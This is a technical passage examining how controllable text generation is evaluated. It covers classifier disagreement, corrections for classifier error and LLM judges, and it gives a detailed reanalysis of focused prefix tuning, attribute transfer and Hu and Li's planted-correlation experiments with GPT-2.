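An evaluator trained on the same skewed corpus as the generator can give high scores to text that has drifted. A classifier that labelled every restaurant review positive and every other review negative would be right 90% of the time on the skewed Yelp selection, but only half the time on balanced data. Used as an evaluator, it would give a perfect score to a model that answered every request for positive text with a restaurant review, even if those reviews were negative.

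A sentiment classifier that Hu and Li trained on reviews with a skewed pairing of subject and sentiment was 83% accurate on a balanced test set, compared with 87% for the one they trained on a large unbiased sample and used for evaluation. The gap is small, but the errors may be concentrated in texts with the less common pairings. Suppose, hypothetically, that the first classifier correctly classified 95% of texts with the usual pairing and 71% of the others. Its accuracy would be 83% on balanced data but 93% on data with the original skew, so testing it only on the skewed data would miss the weakness.

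It helps to train the evaluator and the generator on different corpora. Gu and colleagues trained their sentiment evaluator on Yelp, while their generator learned sentiment from IMDb. Ma and colleagues used a sentiment classifier trained on 15 datasets. For topics, Gu and colleagues used AGNews articles that they had left out of the generator's training. This prevents the evaluator from recognising particular articles, but both sets come from the same archive and have the same tendencies.

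### Twelve systems under three classifiers

Lorandi and Belz tested how much the choice of classifier matters. They ran 12 published systems on the same four sets of prompts, and scored sentiment and topic with three classifiers each. (For control over which keywords appear, they matched words instead.) On real AGNews items, the three topic classifiers were almost equally accurate, between 93.8% and 94.8%. On generated text, they disagreed by as much as 17 points:

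| System | Topics requested | DistilBERT | BERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | Sci/tech only | 68.6 | 65.9 | 81.9 |
| CAT-PAW | Sci/tech only | 58.3 | 55.2 | 72.6 |
| Prior CTG | All four | 87.0 | 85.6 | 80.2 |
| GeDi | All four | 85.8 | 85.4 | 80.7 |
| LLaMa2 70B, plain instruction | All four | 59.2 | 59.9 | 47.6 |

DeBERTa gave higher scores than the other two classifiers to the two systems that Lorandi and Belz tested only on sci/tech, and lower scores than the others to every system they tested on all four topics. This bears on the forced-choice problem, since the simplest explanation is that DeBERTa assigns generated text to sci/tech too readily, though it could also be better than the others at spotting real technology stories. Lorandi and Belz took it from Gu's group, so it is closely related to the classifier that produced Ma and colleagues' sci/tech scores.

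The sentiment classifiers also disagreed. Two of them scored GeDi at 95.0 and 97.6, ahead of the prefix-based Prior CTG, while the third scored it at 81.0, well behind. The third classifier had missed 27% of the positive reviews in real Yelp data. Averaging three classifiers, as Lorandi and Belz do, reduces errors specific to one of them but can't remove a bias they all share, which the topic classifiers may have because all three were trained on AGNews.

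Lorandi and Belz also compared their scores with those in the original papers. They could do this for six of the systems, which gave eight pairs of scores. The new score was lower in five pairs. The correlation between old and new scores was only 0.31, where 1 would mean that one set predicts the other exactly. Lorandi and Belz conclude that published claims may substantially misrepresent what the systems can do.

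Much of that result depends on one pair of scores, those for DExperts, which fell from 95.4 to 50.5. The other seven new scores are on average 1.5 points higher than the originals, and without DExperts the correlation rises to about 0.74. A system that ignored the requested sentiment would score about 50. Lorandi and Belz point out the drop for DExperts but do not explain it. Gu and colleagues' system, run under the name Multi CTG, scored 50.1 for sentiment, 24.9 for topic and 12.5 for both at once, almost exactly the chance levels of 50, 25 and 12.5. In the original paper it averaged 86.7 for sentiment and 84.8 for topic. Scores this close to chance suggest that the control was not working in the new runs, or that the outputs were mislabelled, rather than that the old classifiers gave scores that were too high.

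The disagreement among classifiers on the same texts is the more reliable finding, because a faulty run can't produce it. Lorandi and Belz cite focused prefix tuning, but it is not among the 12 systems, so their work neither confirms nor contradicts Ma and colleagues' results.

### Correcting for classifier error

If a classifier's accuracy is known, simple arithmetic can undo some of its errors. Let $t$ be the true match rate and $c$ the accuracy of the classifier for a confounder with two values. The researcher records a match either when the text matches and the classifier is right, or when it does not match and the classifier is wrong. If errors are independent of content,

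$$m = t\,c + (1-t)(1-c), \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{m + c - 1}{2c - 1}$$

Classifier errors pull the measured rate $m$ towards 50%. Hu and Li's category classifier for Yelp was 85% accurate, so a perfect link would give a measured rate of 85%, and the 75% in the table of eight outputs would correspond to a true rate of about 86%. Correcting for classifier errors also magnifies random error, by a factor of 1.4 when the classifier's accuracy $c$ is 85% and by 5 when it is 60%.

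The independence assumption can fail. For one of Hu and Li's models, the formula corrects a measured match rate of 89% to an impossible 106%. The classifier was probably more accurate on the generated texts than on real reviews, perhaps because a model writes more stereotyped restaurant reviews than customers do. Human raters also estimated the match rate for four of Hu and Li's models. The correction moves one of the classifier's figures closer to the raters' estimate and the other three further away. This check is rough, because the raters labelled only 100 sentences per model and make errors of their own, but it gives little reason to trust the corrected numbers over the raw ones.

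Classifiers often make one kind of error more than the other. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction from 1978, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, that allows for this. Let $q_1$ be the share of texts with the attribute that the classifier recognises, and $q_0$ the share of texts without it that the classifier rejects. If the classifier finds the attribute in a share $p$ of the texts, the estimated true share is

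$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

When $q_0 = q_1 = c$, this reduces to the formula for the match rate. The correction matters most for rare attributes. If 3% of texts are about films and the classifier is right 90% of the time on both kinds of text, it will flag about 12% of all texts as being about films. Estimating $q_0$ and $q_1$ requires human labels. In one example from Lee and colleagues, with $q_0 = 0.7$, $q_1 = 0.9$ and a measured share of 30%, it takes about 200 labelled texts to get a confidence interval narrower than 10 points.

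Error rates measured on one system's texts may not hold for another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models judge whether two other models had answered exam questions correctly. The formula that corrects for a judge's errors divides by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. For one judge in biology, this value was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. Using the same error rates for both models can make the corrected comparison favour the wrong one, and Fiedler found a case of this in the exam data. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a similar problem in content moderation, where the correction is inaccurate if the riskiest or most widely viewed items are also the hardest to label.

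Studies of attribute transfer are especially vulnerable to this problem because the drift itself changes the content. Suppose two models both produce the requested sentiment 90% of the time, but one writes only about films and the other never does. If a sentiment classifier is 95% accurate on text about films and 80% accurate on other text, the measured relevance will be 86% for the first model and 74% for the second. The comparison would wrongly suggest that drifting towards films improves control or, if the two accuracies were swapped, that attribute transfer had occurred.

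### People and language models as judges

Human raters can answer the exact question at issue, but they often disagree. In Gu and colleagues' study, three evaluators rated each text from 1 to 5 for relevance and fluency. Their agreement was 0.36 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human ratings supported the classifiers' results for sentiment and topic but not for toxicity, where the evaluators gave the best rating to the system with the worst automatic score.

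Language models are cheaper and can judge any attribute a prompt can describe, but their reliability varies with the attribute. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares human ratings with those from 240 combinations of model, prompt and rating scale. The average error per text exceeded half a point in 3% of the designs for sentiment and 83% for toxicity. More detailed prompts improved the toxicity judgments but made almost no difference for sentiment. Scales from −3 to 3 inflated toxicity ratings by 0.31 on average.

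*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) compares judge and human ratings of 200 generated requests. The correlation was 0.80 for brevity but only 0.44 for informality, the attribute on which the human raters also agreed least with one another. So some of the disagreement between judge and humans comes from the attribute being vague, and a better judge would not remove it.

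For steered text, a judge model often agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) cites a check of the judge used in AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. The correlation was 0.58 between the judge and the raters and 0.57 among the raters, but only five people rated texts, 30 each. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) compares people's and a judge's decisions about which of two texts put more emphasis on a given value. Agreement between people and the judge (kappa) was 0.51, higher than the 0.39 among three families of judge models.

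Rankings seem more dependable than absolute scores. Xenos and colleagues had 23 people rate 296 responses. Their ratings put five methods in the same order as the judge's did, although the judge was stricter about fluency. Clear categories also help. The judge in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) labels each answer as related to the target concept, normal, or corrupted, so it never has to put an unrelated answer in the target category. It matched human labels in 94% of cases.

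*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), a study of 20 datasets, recommends checking a judge against human labels for each new task. For attribute transfer, one overall agreement figure doesn't show whether the judge's errors depend on the subject. A researcher studying film reviews would need human labels for positive and negative texts about films and about other subjects, ideally including texts from every system being compared. With 50 texts in each of these four groups, an accuracy of 85% in any one group would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction.

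## The study that named the effect

Ma and colleagues presented focused prefix tuning at a computational linguistics conference in 2023 and published a journal version with the same main claims in 2024. All the experiments use GPT-2 Medium, a 345-million-parameter model from 2019. It only continues text and was not trained to follow instructions, so the results are now of historical interest. They matter because the case for attribute transfer as a named effect began with them.

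For the sentiment task, Ma and colleagues used half of IMDb to train one prefix for positive reviews and one for negative reviews. For the topic task, they trained a prefix for each of the four AGNews topics. Every prefix is ten positions long. They then generated 20 continuations for each combination of prompt and requested sentiment or topic. The sentiment task used 15 prompts, such as "The chicken" and "The lake", which produced 600 texts per system. The topic task used 20 prompts, such as "In summary", which produced 1,600 texts per system. They chose sci/tech as the implicit attribute in the sentiment task and negative sentiment in the topic task.

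### What the texts in each corpus have in common

Two figures support the choice of implicit attributes. A topic classifier with no category for films labels up to 98% of the IMDb reviews as sci/tech, and up to 94% of the training texts count as negative. The paper mentions only IMDb when it gives these figures, but the 94% can't describe IMDb, because half of its labelled reviews are positive. According to the documentation on Hugging Face, positive reviews have a rating of at least 7 out of 10 and negative ones 4 or less. A classifier that labelled 94% of these reviews negative would be wrong about at least 88% of the positive ones, so the figure presumably describes AGNews.

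The figure is given as "up to" 94%, so it could be the share for AGNews as a whole or only for the most negative of its four topics. Negativity would be a corpus-wide tendency in the first case, but could be partly linked to the topic labels in the second. This matters because the proposed remedy treats the two kinds of tendency differently.

### Two systems and two scores

The argument for attribute transfer starts from a comparison of two systems trained on IMDb:

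| System | Relevance of the requested sentiment | Relevance of sci/tech |
|---|---|---|
| DExperts | 81.95 | 76.54 |
| Prefix tuning | 71.94 | 90.64 |

Ma and colleagues take this to mean that the desired attribute weakens as the implicit one strengthens. But when two systems differ on both scores, the one with the higher implicit score must have either a higher or a lower desired score, so this pattern would have an even chance of appearing even if the two attributes were unrelated.

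The systems also differ in construction. DExperts adds only the difference between its expert and anti-expert to GPT-2's logits, which could keep films out of the text and separately strengthen the sentiment. The design of DExperts would then explain both scores, even if talk of films did not weaken the sentiment.

DExperts is also weak evidence for a relation based on two points, because its score fell from about 95 to chance when Lorandi and Belz reran it. Liu and colleagues built the original with a larger GPT-2 than Ma and colleagues used, and with about 4,000 film reviews per sentiment from a different collection, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

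Ma and colleagues report only average scores, but they could have tested the relation within a single system. Their classifiers scored each of the 600 prefix-tuned texts for both sentiment and sci/tech. If drift towards films weakens control, texts on the same prompt with higher sci/tech scores should tend to have lower scores for the requested sentiment.

### Comparison with the untrained model

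Bias here is the distance of sci/tech relevance from 50. On the sentiment prompts, prefix tuning's score of 90.64 gives a bias of 40.64, but GPT-2 already has a bias of 27.45, so prefix tuning adds only 13.19.

The bias score does not show whether GPT-2's relevance was 77.45 or 22.55, but the DExperts result makes 77.45 much more likely. DExperts scored 76.54, and it is hard to see how the difference it adds to GPT-2 could have raised sci/tech by 54 points. A score of 77 for ordinary continuations of "The chicken" or "The lake" probably reflects the classifier more than the texts. Even so, the same classifier scored the prefix-tuned texts 13 points higher on the same prompts, and some of the samples are plainly about films. This is reasonable evidence that an implicit attribute leaked.

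The topic task shows no sign of a leak. The bias score is the distance, in either direction, from 50% negative sentiment, and it is 14.48 for GPT-2 and 13.94 for prefix tuning. If AGNews really is 94% negative and the prefixes had reproduced that, their bias would be about 44. The scores could hide a leak only if GPT-2's output were 35.52% negative and the prefixes' output 63.94%, and nothing else in the results suggests this.

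Individual samples show the kind of drift that Ma and colleagues have in mind. When the requested topic was business and the opening words were "Emphasised are", the plain prefix produced a sentence about Donald Rumsfeld and the war on terrorism. When the topic was sport and the opening words were "Prior to this", another prefix-based baseline produced text about a court hearing for tax evasion. Such failures were the exception, since the plain prefixes averaged 84.75 for the requested topic. They also have a simpler explanation than negativity. All four topics come from the same news archive, so a weak prefix may let the model write some other kind of news.

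### Subtracting what the whole corpus teaches

Focused prefix tuning is meant to remove the implicit attribute while the model is writing. It needs two prefixes. The specific prefix is an ordinary one, which a developer trains only on texts with the wanted label, such as the positive reviews. The general prefix comes from training on the whole corpus, positive and negative reviews together, so it should learn what film reviews have in common but not favour either sentiment. At each step the program runs the model once with each prefix and combines the two sets of logits:

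$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\alpha z_t^{\text{specific}} - (\alpha - 1)\, z_t^{\text{general}}\big)$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is plain prefix tuning. Ma and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 3 for sentiment and 1.1 for topic.

The effect is easier to see in probabilities. A logit equals the logarithm of the token's probability plus a constant that makes no difference to softmax. Writing $p_s$ and $p_g$ for a token's probability under the specific and general prefixes,

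$$P \;\propto\; \frac{p_s^{\,\alpha}}{p_g^{\,\alpha-1}} = p_s \left(\frac{p_s}{p_g}\right)^{\alpha - 1}$$

The method starts from the token probabilities under the specific prefix, including those of film-related words, and multiplies each one by a power of the ratio between that token's probabilities under the two prefixes. A token that is equally likely under both prefixes has a ratio of 1, so its probability changes only when the program rescales the results to add up to 1.

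That rescaling can lower the probability of a shared word but never raise it. The total before rescaling is

$$\sum p_s \left(\frac{p_s}{p_g}\right)^{\alpha-1} = \sum p_g \left(\frac{p_s}{p_g}\right)^{\alpha} \;\ge\; \left(\sum p_g\, \frac{p_s}{p_g}\right)^{\alpha} = 1$$

where the inequality holds because the average of a convex power is at least the power of the average. A shared word therefore loses ground only to the extent that the two prefixes disagree about other words.

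This example uses a vocabulary of three words and invented probabilities. "Film" is common in all the reviews, "superb" is more common in the positive ones, and "awful" is more common in the negative ones.

| Next word | Specific (positive) prefix | General prefix | GPT-2 alone | Focused prefix tuning, $\alpha = 3$ | Same formula, subtracting GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
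| superb | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| awful | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

For "film", the calculation is $0.5^3/0.5^2 = 0.5$, and the other two words come to 0.432 and 0.128. Dividing by the total of 1.06 gives the fifth column. "Superb" is 1.5 times as likely as "awful" under the specific prefix and 3.4 times as likely after the calculation, but "film" falls only from 0.50 to 0.47, still far above its probability of 0.20 under GPT-2.

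The last column replaces the general prefix with the original GPT-2. The ratio for "film" is now 2.5, because the specific prefix gives the word a much higher probability than GPT-2 does, and the formula raises that probability to 0.93. Subtracting the base model amplifies everything the prefix has learned, which is mostly about cinema.

Starting from GPT-2 instead of the specific prefix would remove the shared tendency almost completely. If the program multiplied GPT-2's probabilities by $(p_s/p_g)^3$, which is the DExperts formula with the general prefix as the anti-expert, "film" would have a probability of 0.18 and "superb" would still be 3.4 times as likely as "awful". On this reasoning, the film vocabulary persists in focused prefix tuning because the method starts from the specific prefix, rather than because of what it subtracts.

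### When the tendency depends on the label

A label-linked tendency has a ratio different from 1, so the method acts on it in the same way as on sentiment. In the skewed Yelp selection, restaurants make up 90% of the positive reviews and half of the whole corpus. If "menu" has a probability of 0.2 in restaurant reviews and "plumber" has the same probability in the other reviews, the positive prefix gives "menu" 0.18 and "plumber" 0.02, while the general prefix gives them 0.10 each. With $\alpha = 3$, "menu" rises to 0.42 and "plumber" nearly disappears. The odds of "menu" over "plumber" rise from 9:1 to 729:1, so a method designed to suppress unlabelled attributes would in this case strengthen one.

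How strongly the subtraction acts also depends on the text so far. A general prefix that fitted the corpus perfectly would predict a mixture of the labels, weighted by how likely each label is given what the model has already written:

$$p_g(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_a p(a \mid x_{<t})\; p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a)$$

Once a text is clearly positive, the general prefix also makes positive words likely, so the ratio is close to 1 and the subtraction has almost no effect. If the text has turned negative, the general prefix makes negative words likely, and the subtraction shifts probability back towards positive ones. In the three-word example, if the context makes a negative review 90% likely and the specific prefix still makes the same predictions, the probability of "superb" rises from 0.41 to 0.51. Focused prefix tuning can therefore correct a lapse in sentiment directly, whatever the subject, so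 better control under this method does not by itself show that films caused the lapse.

For topics, $\alpha = 1.1$ raises the ratio only to the power 0.1. Even a word that occurs only in sports news has a ratio of at most 4 between the sports prefix and a perfectly fitted general one. Since $4^{0.1}$ is about 1.15, the topic version is nearly plain prefix tuning.

### The filter on unlikely words

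Ratios are unreliable for rare tokens. If the specific prefix gives a nonsensical token a probability of 0.0001 and the general prefix gives it 0.000001, the ratio is 100. With $\alpha = 3$, the token's weight becomes 1, higher than any ordinary word's. Ma and colleagues prevent this with top-p filtering. The program goes through the tokens from most to least probable, keeps them until their total probability reaches 0.8, and excludes the rest before subtracting.

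They took the idea from Liu and colleagues' DExperts, which uses the base model's probabilities to determine which tokens are eligible. Focused prefix tuning uses the specific prefix's probabilities instead, so a word that is likely under GPT-2 is excluded if it is too unlikely under a model trained on film reviews. The film corpus therefore also influences the text by limiting which words are available.

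### How the results compare with the derivation

These are the scores on both tasks, with the bias towards or away from the implicit attribute in each:

| System | Sentiment: relevance | Sentiment: bias | Topic: relevance | Topic: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no control | 52.89 | 27.45 | 33.79 | 14.48 |
| DExperts | 81.95 | 26.54 | – | – |
| Prefix tuning | 71.94 | 40.64 | 84.75 | 13.94 |
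| Contrastive prefix tuning | 78.73 | 39.89 | 85.75 | 12.42 |
| Focused prefix tuning | 80.33 | 34.81 | 86.46 | 12.14 |
| Contrastive focused prefix tuning | 88.95 | 34.72 | 86.68 | 11.30 |
| Focused, subtracting frozen GPT-2 | 67.88 | 40.00 | 83.72 | 13.65 |

For sentiment, focused prefix tuning improves relevance by 8.39 points over plain prefix tuning and lowers the bias by 5.83 points, removing 44% of the 13.19-point rise over GPT-2. Ma and colleagues give no error estimates. If the 600 texts are independent, the standard error of a difference between two systems (the typical size of a chance difference) is about 2.5 points for relevance and 2 for bias, so both improvements are probably real. For topic, the changes of 1.71 and 1.80 points could easily be chance, as expected with $\alpha$ so close to 1.

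The sentiment results agree in direction with the derivation. Control improves, the film tendency weakens without disappearing, and DExperts, which starts from GPT-2, shows no rise in bias. In one sample, given "The last time" and a positive target, the plain prefix continued with "I saw this film was as a kid". Focused prefix tuning also began with "I saw this film" but went on to call it "a remarkable turning point in my career", which is more positive but still about film.

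The reduction is larger than the three-word example would suggest, in which "film" loses only about a tenth of what it had gained over GPT-2. The example assumes that both prefixes learned the film vocabulary equally well, but the general prefix had twice as many reviews to learn from and may have learned it better. If the general prefix gave "film" 0.6 and the other words 0.2 each, focused prefix tuning would lower "film" to 0.28 instead of 0.47. So the outcome depends heavily on small differences in how well each prefix fits, which a developer does not control directly.

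The experiment with frozen GPT-2 fits the derivation less well. Ma and colleagues replaced the logits of the general prefix with those of the original model, which should have amplified the talk of films. Instead, the bias was 40.00, slightly below the 40.64 of plain prefix tuning, although it could have risen as high as 50. Relevance fell to 67.88, about 4 points below plain prefix tuning, but a drop of that size could be due to chance.

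Several things could explain why the bias did not rise. The topic classifier was trained on news, so it may not rate a text with more film vocabulary as more like technology news. The amplification may also be brief. GPT-2 reads the same context as the prefix, so once a text has mentioned a film, GPT-2 also gives words about actors and plots a higher probability, and the ratio for those words returns to about 1. The first mention of a film would still be more likely, though, so this can only be part of the explanation. Ma and colleagues also give no separate value of $\alpha$ for this model. The one-step calculation is at best a rough guide to what happens over a whole text.

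The experiment does support taking the subtrahend from the same corpus. Subtracting the general prefix gave 12 points more relevance and 5 points less bias than subtracting frozen GPT-2. Liu and colleagues found something similar with the roles reversed. Their "anti-only" version, which has the same algebraic form, uses the base model as the expert and subtracts an "anti-expert" trained on the unwanted sentiment. On neutral prompts with a positive target, it produced positive text 61% of the time, compared with 94% when both the expert and the anti-expert were trained on film reviews. They attribute the same design's weaker performance on toxic text to a less effective contrast, because the base model and the anti-expert represent different kinds of text.

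### Better control without less drift

The sentiment task has six controlled systems instead of two, which allows another check of the supposed relation. The correlation between relevance and bias is −0.60 across all six, and −0.81 without DExperts. Both are negative, as attribute transfer predicts, but such values can arise by chance with only five or six systems, and all the systems except DExperts are variants of one method.

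The contrastive versions are more informative because they change one thing at a time. They use a training method by Qian, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes*, who train the prefixes for all the labels together. To the usual maximum-likelihood loss they add a discriminative loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_d = -\log \frac{p(y)\, p(x \mid y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\, p(x \mid y')}$$

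where $y$ is the correct label of text $x$ and the sum runs over all the labels. The loss falls when the right prefix makes the text more probable and the other prefixes make it less so. As Qian and colleagues point out, leaving it out gives ordinary prefix tuning.

Words that are equally likely under every prefix cancel in the fraction, so the contrastive loss neither rewards nor penalizes learning about cinema, which the maximum-likelihood loss still rewards. Adding the contrastive loss should therefore produce stronger sentiment and about as much talk of films, as the table shows. Adding it to plain prefix tuning raised relevance by 6.79 and lowered the bias by only 0.75. Adding it to focused prefix tuning raised relevance by 8.62 and lowered the bias by 0.09.

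The contrastive loss recovered about as much sentiment control as focused prefix tuning did, but left the tendency to write about films almost unchanged. This is the strongest evidence in the study against treating drift as the main cause of weak control. It also weakens the claim by Ma and colleagues that texts from the contrastive version of their method are well controlled "without transferring by implicit attributes", because the bias of those texts is still 7.27 points above GPT-2's. On a skewed corpus, the discriminative loss would reward a positive prefix for writing about restaurants, because restaurants help to tell the labels apart.

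Ma and colleagues left out GeDi's bias because its decoding affects fluency too much for a fair comparison. GeDi would have been a useful further case because it had the highest relevance of any system, 97.32 for sentiment and 95.47 for topic, so a relation with the implicit attribute should have shown up clearly.

Ma and colleagues measure fluency by perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text easy to predict. Focused prefix tuning has the best score for sentiment, 20.48, compared with 41.59 for DExperts and 68.52 for GPT-2. This is probably because film reviews are conventional and therefore easy to predict, rather than because ten trained positions made GPT-2 three times as fluent. If so, the drift that the method is supposed to prevent may improve its perplexity score. Lorandi and Belz found an extreme case of predictable text in CTRL, an older system. On topics, it had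 the lowest perplexity of the systems they compared, but only 8.5% of its three-word sequences were distinct, compared with about 60% or more for every other system. Ma and colleagues report no measure of variety.

### Three attributes at once

Ma and colleagues also tried to control sentiment, topic and toxicity (abusive language) together, always asking for non-toxic text. Each attribute gets its own pair of prefixes, and the program adds up the three sets of combined logits:

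$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{3} \big(\alpha z_t^{\text{specific}_i} - (\alpha - 1)\, z_t^{\text{general}_i}\big)\right)$$

Adding logits multiplies probabilities, and each of the three terms reflects GPT-2's own next-word probabilities. Even if the prefixes changed nothing, those probabilities would be cubed and rescaled, so three words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would end up with about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. This alone makes the text more predictable.

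The three lists of eligible tokens might have no token in common, so Ma and colleagues also change the filter, applying it only to the topic. The topic list is the longest, averaging about 489 tokens, compared with 166 for sentiment.

| System | Topic | Sentiment | Non-toxic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive prefixes, semi-supervised | 76.9 | 74.4 | 92.7 | 81.3 |
| Gu and colleagues | 84.7 | 85.7 | 90.7 | 87.0 |
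| Focused prefix tuning | 88.0 | 77.8 | 93.7 | 86.5 |

Focused prefix tuning and the system of Gu and colleagues have about the same average, but focused prefix tuning is 3 points better on topic and 8 points worse on sentiment, the attribute with the clearest leak in the first task. The results may not be directly comparable. All four figures for the semi-supervised prefixes match those in the paper by Gu and colleagues to the decimal, which suggests that they were taken from that paper and not from a new run. Gu and colleagues used 35 prompts and a sentiment classifier trained on Yelp, whereas Ma and colleagues used 15 prompts for this task.

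An average also doesn't show how often a text satisfies every request. Lorandi and Belz measured this for Prior CTG, a related prefix-based system. It got the sentiment right in 85.5% of texts and the topic right in 64.9%, an average of 75.2%, but it got both right in only 53.9%. If the scores for focused prefix tuning were percentages of successful texts, topic and sentiment would both be right in between 66% and 78% of texts.

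The detailed results of Gu and colleagues contain a possible trace of the film leak. The figures below are averages over positive and negative requests, with the sentiment score first and the topic score second:

| Topic requested | GeDi | Contrastive prefixes | Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 74 / 71 | 80 / 73 | 75 / 65 |
| Sports | 72 / 75 | 55 / 84 | 82 / 83 |
| Business | 76 / 65 | 72 / 60 | 94 / 94 |
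| Sci/tech | 81 / 85 | 92 / 90 | 96 / 97 |

All three systems do best on both attributes when the requested topic is sci/tech. They learned sentiment from IMDb, and a classifier with only news categories labels film reviews as sci/tech. Drift towards films would therefore count as success for this topic and as failure for the others. Part of the pattern must have another source, since GeDi also scores highest on sci/tech when it controls only topic. Still, the leak may raise the sci/tech score, and with it the average over the four topics.

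Gu and colleagues provide some independent evidence that differences between whole corpora interfere with control. Their system represents texts as points in a space and includes a loss that pulls the average points of the sentiment, topic and toxicity corpora together. Without that loss, sentiment relevance fell from 86.7 to 71.6 and topic relevance from 84.8 to 75.9. They attribute the drops to biases in the different training datasets, which make it hard to find texts that combine the attributes. They did not measure whether the output contained more discussion of films, so the experiment does not show that an implicit attribute filled the text.

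### Weights set by hand, and the cost

For the three-attribute task, Ma and colleagues set the balance of topic, sentiment and toxicity by hand, separately for each combination:

| Combination | Topic : sentiment : non-toxic |
|---|---|
| World or sports, negative | 6 : 5 : 1.5 |
| Business or sci/tech, negative | 7 : 6 : 1.5 |
| World, positive | 3 : 12 : 1.5 |
| Sports, business or sci/tech, positive | 4 : 14 : 1.5 |

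Sentiment gets slightly less weight than topic for negative text, but three and a half to four times as much for positive text. This is consistent with the news prefixes also encoding negativity, although GPT-2's own tendencies or a weak positive prefix would require the same adjustment. The proportions are nearly the same for all four topics, which suggests a corpus-wide pattern more than one confined to world and business news, but they are too coarse to be conclusive.

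The hand-set weights also make the scores harder to interpret. Ma and colleagues do not say which prompts they used to choose the weights. If they used the 15 test prompts, the scores would be somewhat inflated. Either way, a user who wants a new combination has to find new weights. Ma and colleagues list the choice of $\alpha$, which trades control against fluency, among the method's limitations.

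With focused prefix tuning, a developer can train each pair of prefixes separately and add an attribute later, whereas the system of Gu and colleagues has to be retrained on all the corpora together. However, focused prefix tuning has to run the model twice for every token. Generating one text took 2.5 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds for plain or contrastive prefixes and 3.2 seconds for GeDi. The time for focused prefix tuning grows roughly in proportion to the number of attributes.

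## Experiments that plant or expose a correlation

When two published systems differ in their output, the cause may be the training corpus or the system design. Some researchers narrow down the cause by setting how often an unlabelled attribute occurs with each label, so that they know what a model could have learned from the corpus. Others look for a correlation already in the corpus and test whether control fails when the user asks for the less common combination. Most of these experiments date from the early 2020s and used models with well under a billion parameters, so the effects may differ in size in current systems.

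### A planted link in reviews and biographies

Hu and Li built two skewed training sets. The first is the skewed Yelp selection, with its 90% link between business category and sentiment. It has 510,000 training reviews, but only 10,000 are labelled with a business category, and about 1,000 of those have the less common pairing. The second has 43,000 online biographies with gender labels. Hu and Li sorted the occupations into two groups, one with nurses, dietitians and paralegals and the other with rappers, DJs and surgeons, and chose the texts so that gender and group agreed in 95% of cases. Of these biographies, 3,000 have occupation labels, and 150 of those have the less common pairing.

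Every model builds on the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, and generates at most 20 tokens. In the results, control is the percentage of 10,000 generated texts that a classifier assigns to the requested sentiment or gender. The match rate is 50% when there is no link. For the biographies, it compares the requested gender with the occupation group.

| Model | Yelp: control | Yelp: match | Biographies: control | Biographies: match |
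|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional model | 79.1 | 78.7 | 95.5 | 84.7 |
| Conditional model, also given the confounder | 80.3 | 78.9 | 93.3 | 72.3 |
| GeDi | 80.9 | 74.3 | 86.0 | 75.2 |
| Causal model without balancing | 91.1 | 89.2 | 97.3 | 70.1 |
| Full causal model | 96.3 | 59.8 | 99.2 | 62.4 |

The conditional model is an ordinary language model that Hu and Li trained to write text for a given label. On Yelp its match rate of 78.7% looks lower than the planted 90%, but the category classifier is right only 85% of the time. If the model had inherited the link in full, the classifier would report

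$$0.9 \times 0.85 + 0.1 \times 0.15 = 0.78$$

or 78%, almost exactly the observed figure. For the biographies, where the classifier is 90% accurate, full inheritance would give 86%, and the observed figure is 84.7%. Both results agree closely with the maximum-likelihood derivation, in which a fitted model reproduces whatever correlation the corpus contains.

The human ratings are less tidy. Three raters labelled 100 sentences from the conditional model that also receives the confounder and 100 from the full causal model:

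| Model | Yelp: control | Yelp: match | Biographies: control | Biographies: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional model, also given the confounder | 80 | 73 | 96 | 82 |
| Full causal model | 97 | 56 | 99 | 60 |

With 100 sentences, the margin of error is about 9 points, so 73% is clearly below 90%. Either the model learned only part of the correlation in the Yelp data, or 20 tokens are often too few to show what kind of business the customer is reviewing.

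Hu and Li trained different models on the same skewed texts, but they did not also train the same conditional model on balanced texts, which would have tested the cause directly. This hardly matters for Yelp, since GPT-2 is unlikely to have already associated restaurants with praise and every other business with complaints. It matters more for the biographies, because GPT-2 had probably learned from its original training that nurses tend to be women. The planted link may therefore not be the only source of the 84.7%.

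### Training on reviews that nobody wrote

The causal model has two main parts. An encoder reads a text and is meant to summarise everything except the label in a vector $z$, the confounder, and a decoder writes a text from $z$ and a label $a$. Hu and Li first train both parts to reconstruct the training texts. That alone tends to fail because the text the encoder reads already shows its sentiment, so the encoder can store the sentiment in $z$ and the decoder can then ignore the label.

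The remedy is to make the model write counterfactual texts during training. The program takes a positive restaurant review, computes its $z$, switches the label to negative and lets the decoder write a new review $x'$. In the skewed corpus, negative restaurant reviews are rare, so the model practises on exactly the combination that the data lack. Training then maximises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{vae}} + \gamma_a \mathcal{L}_{\text{cf-}a} + \gamma_z \mathcal{L}_{\text{cf-}z} + \gamma_c \mathcal{L}_{\text{cf-}c}$$

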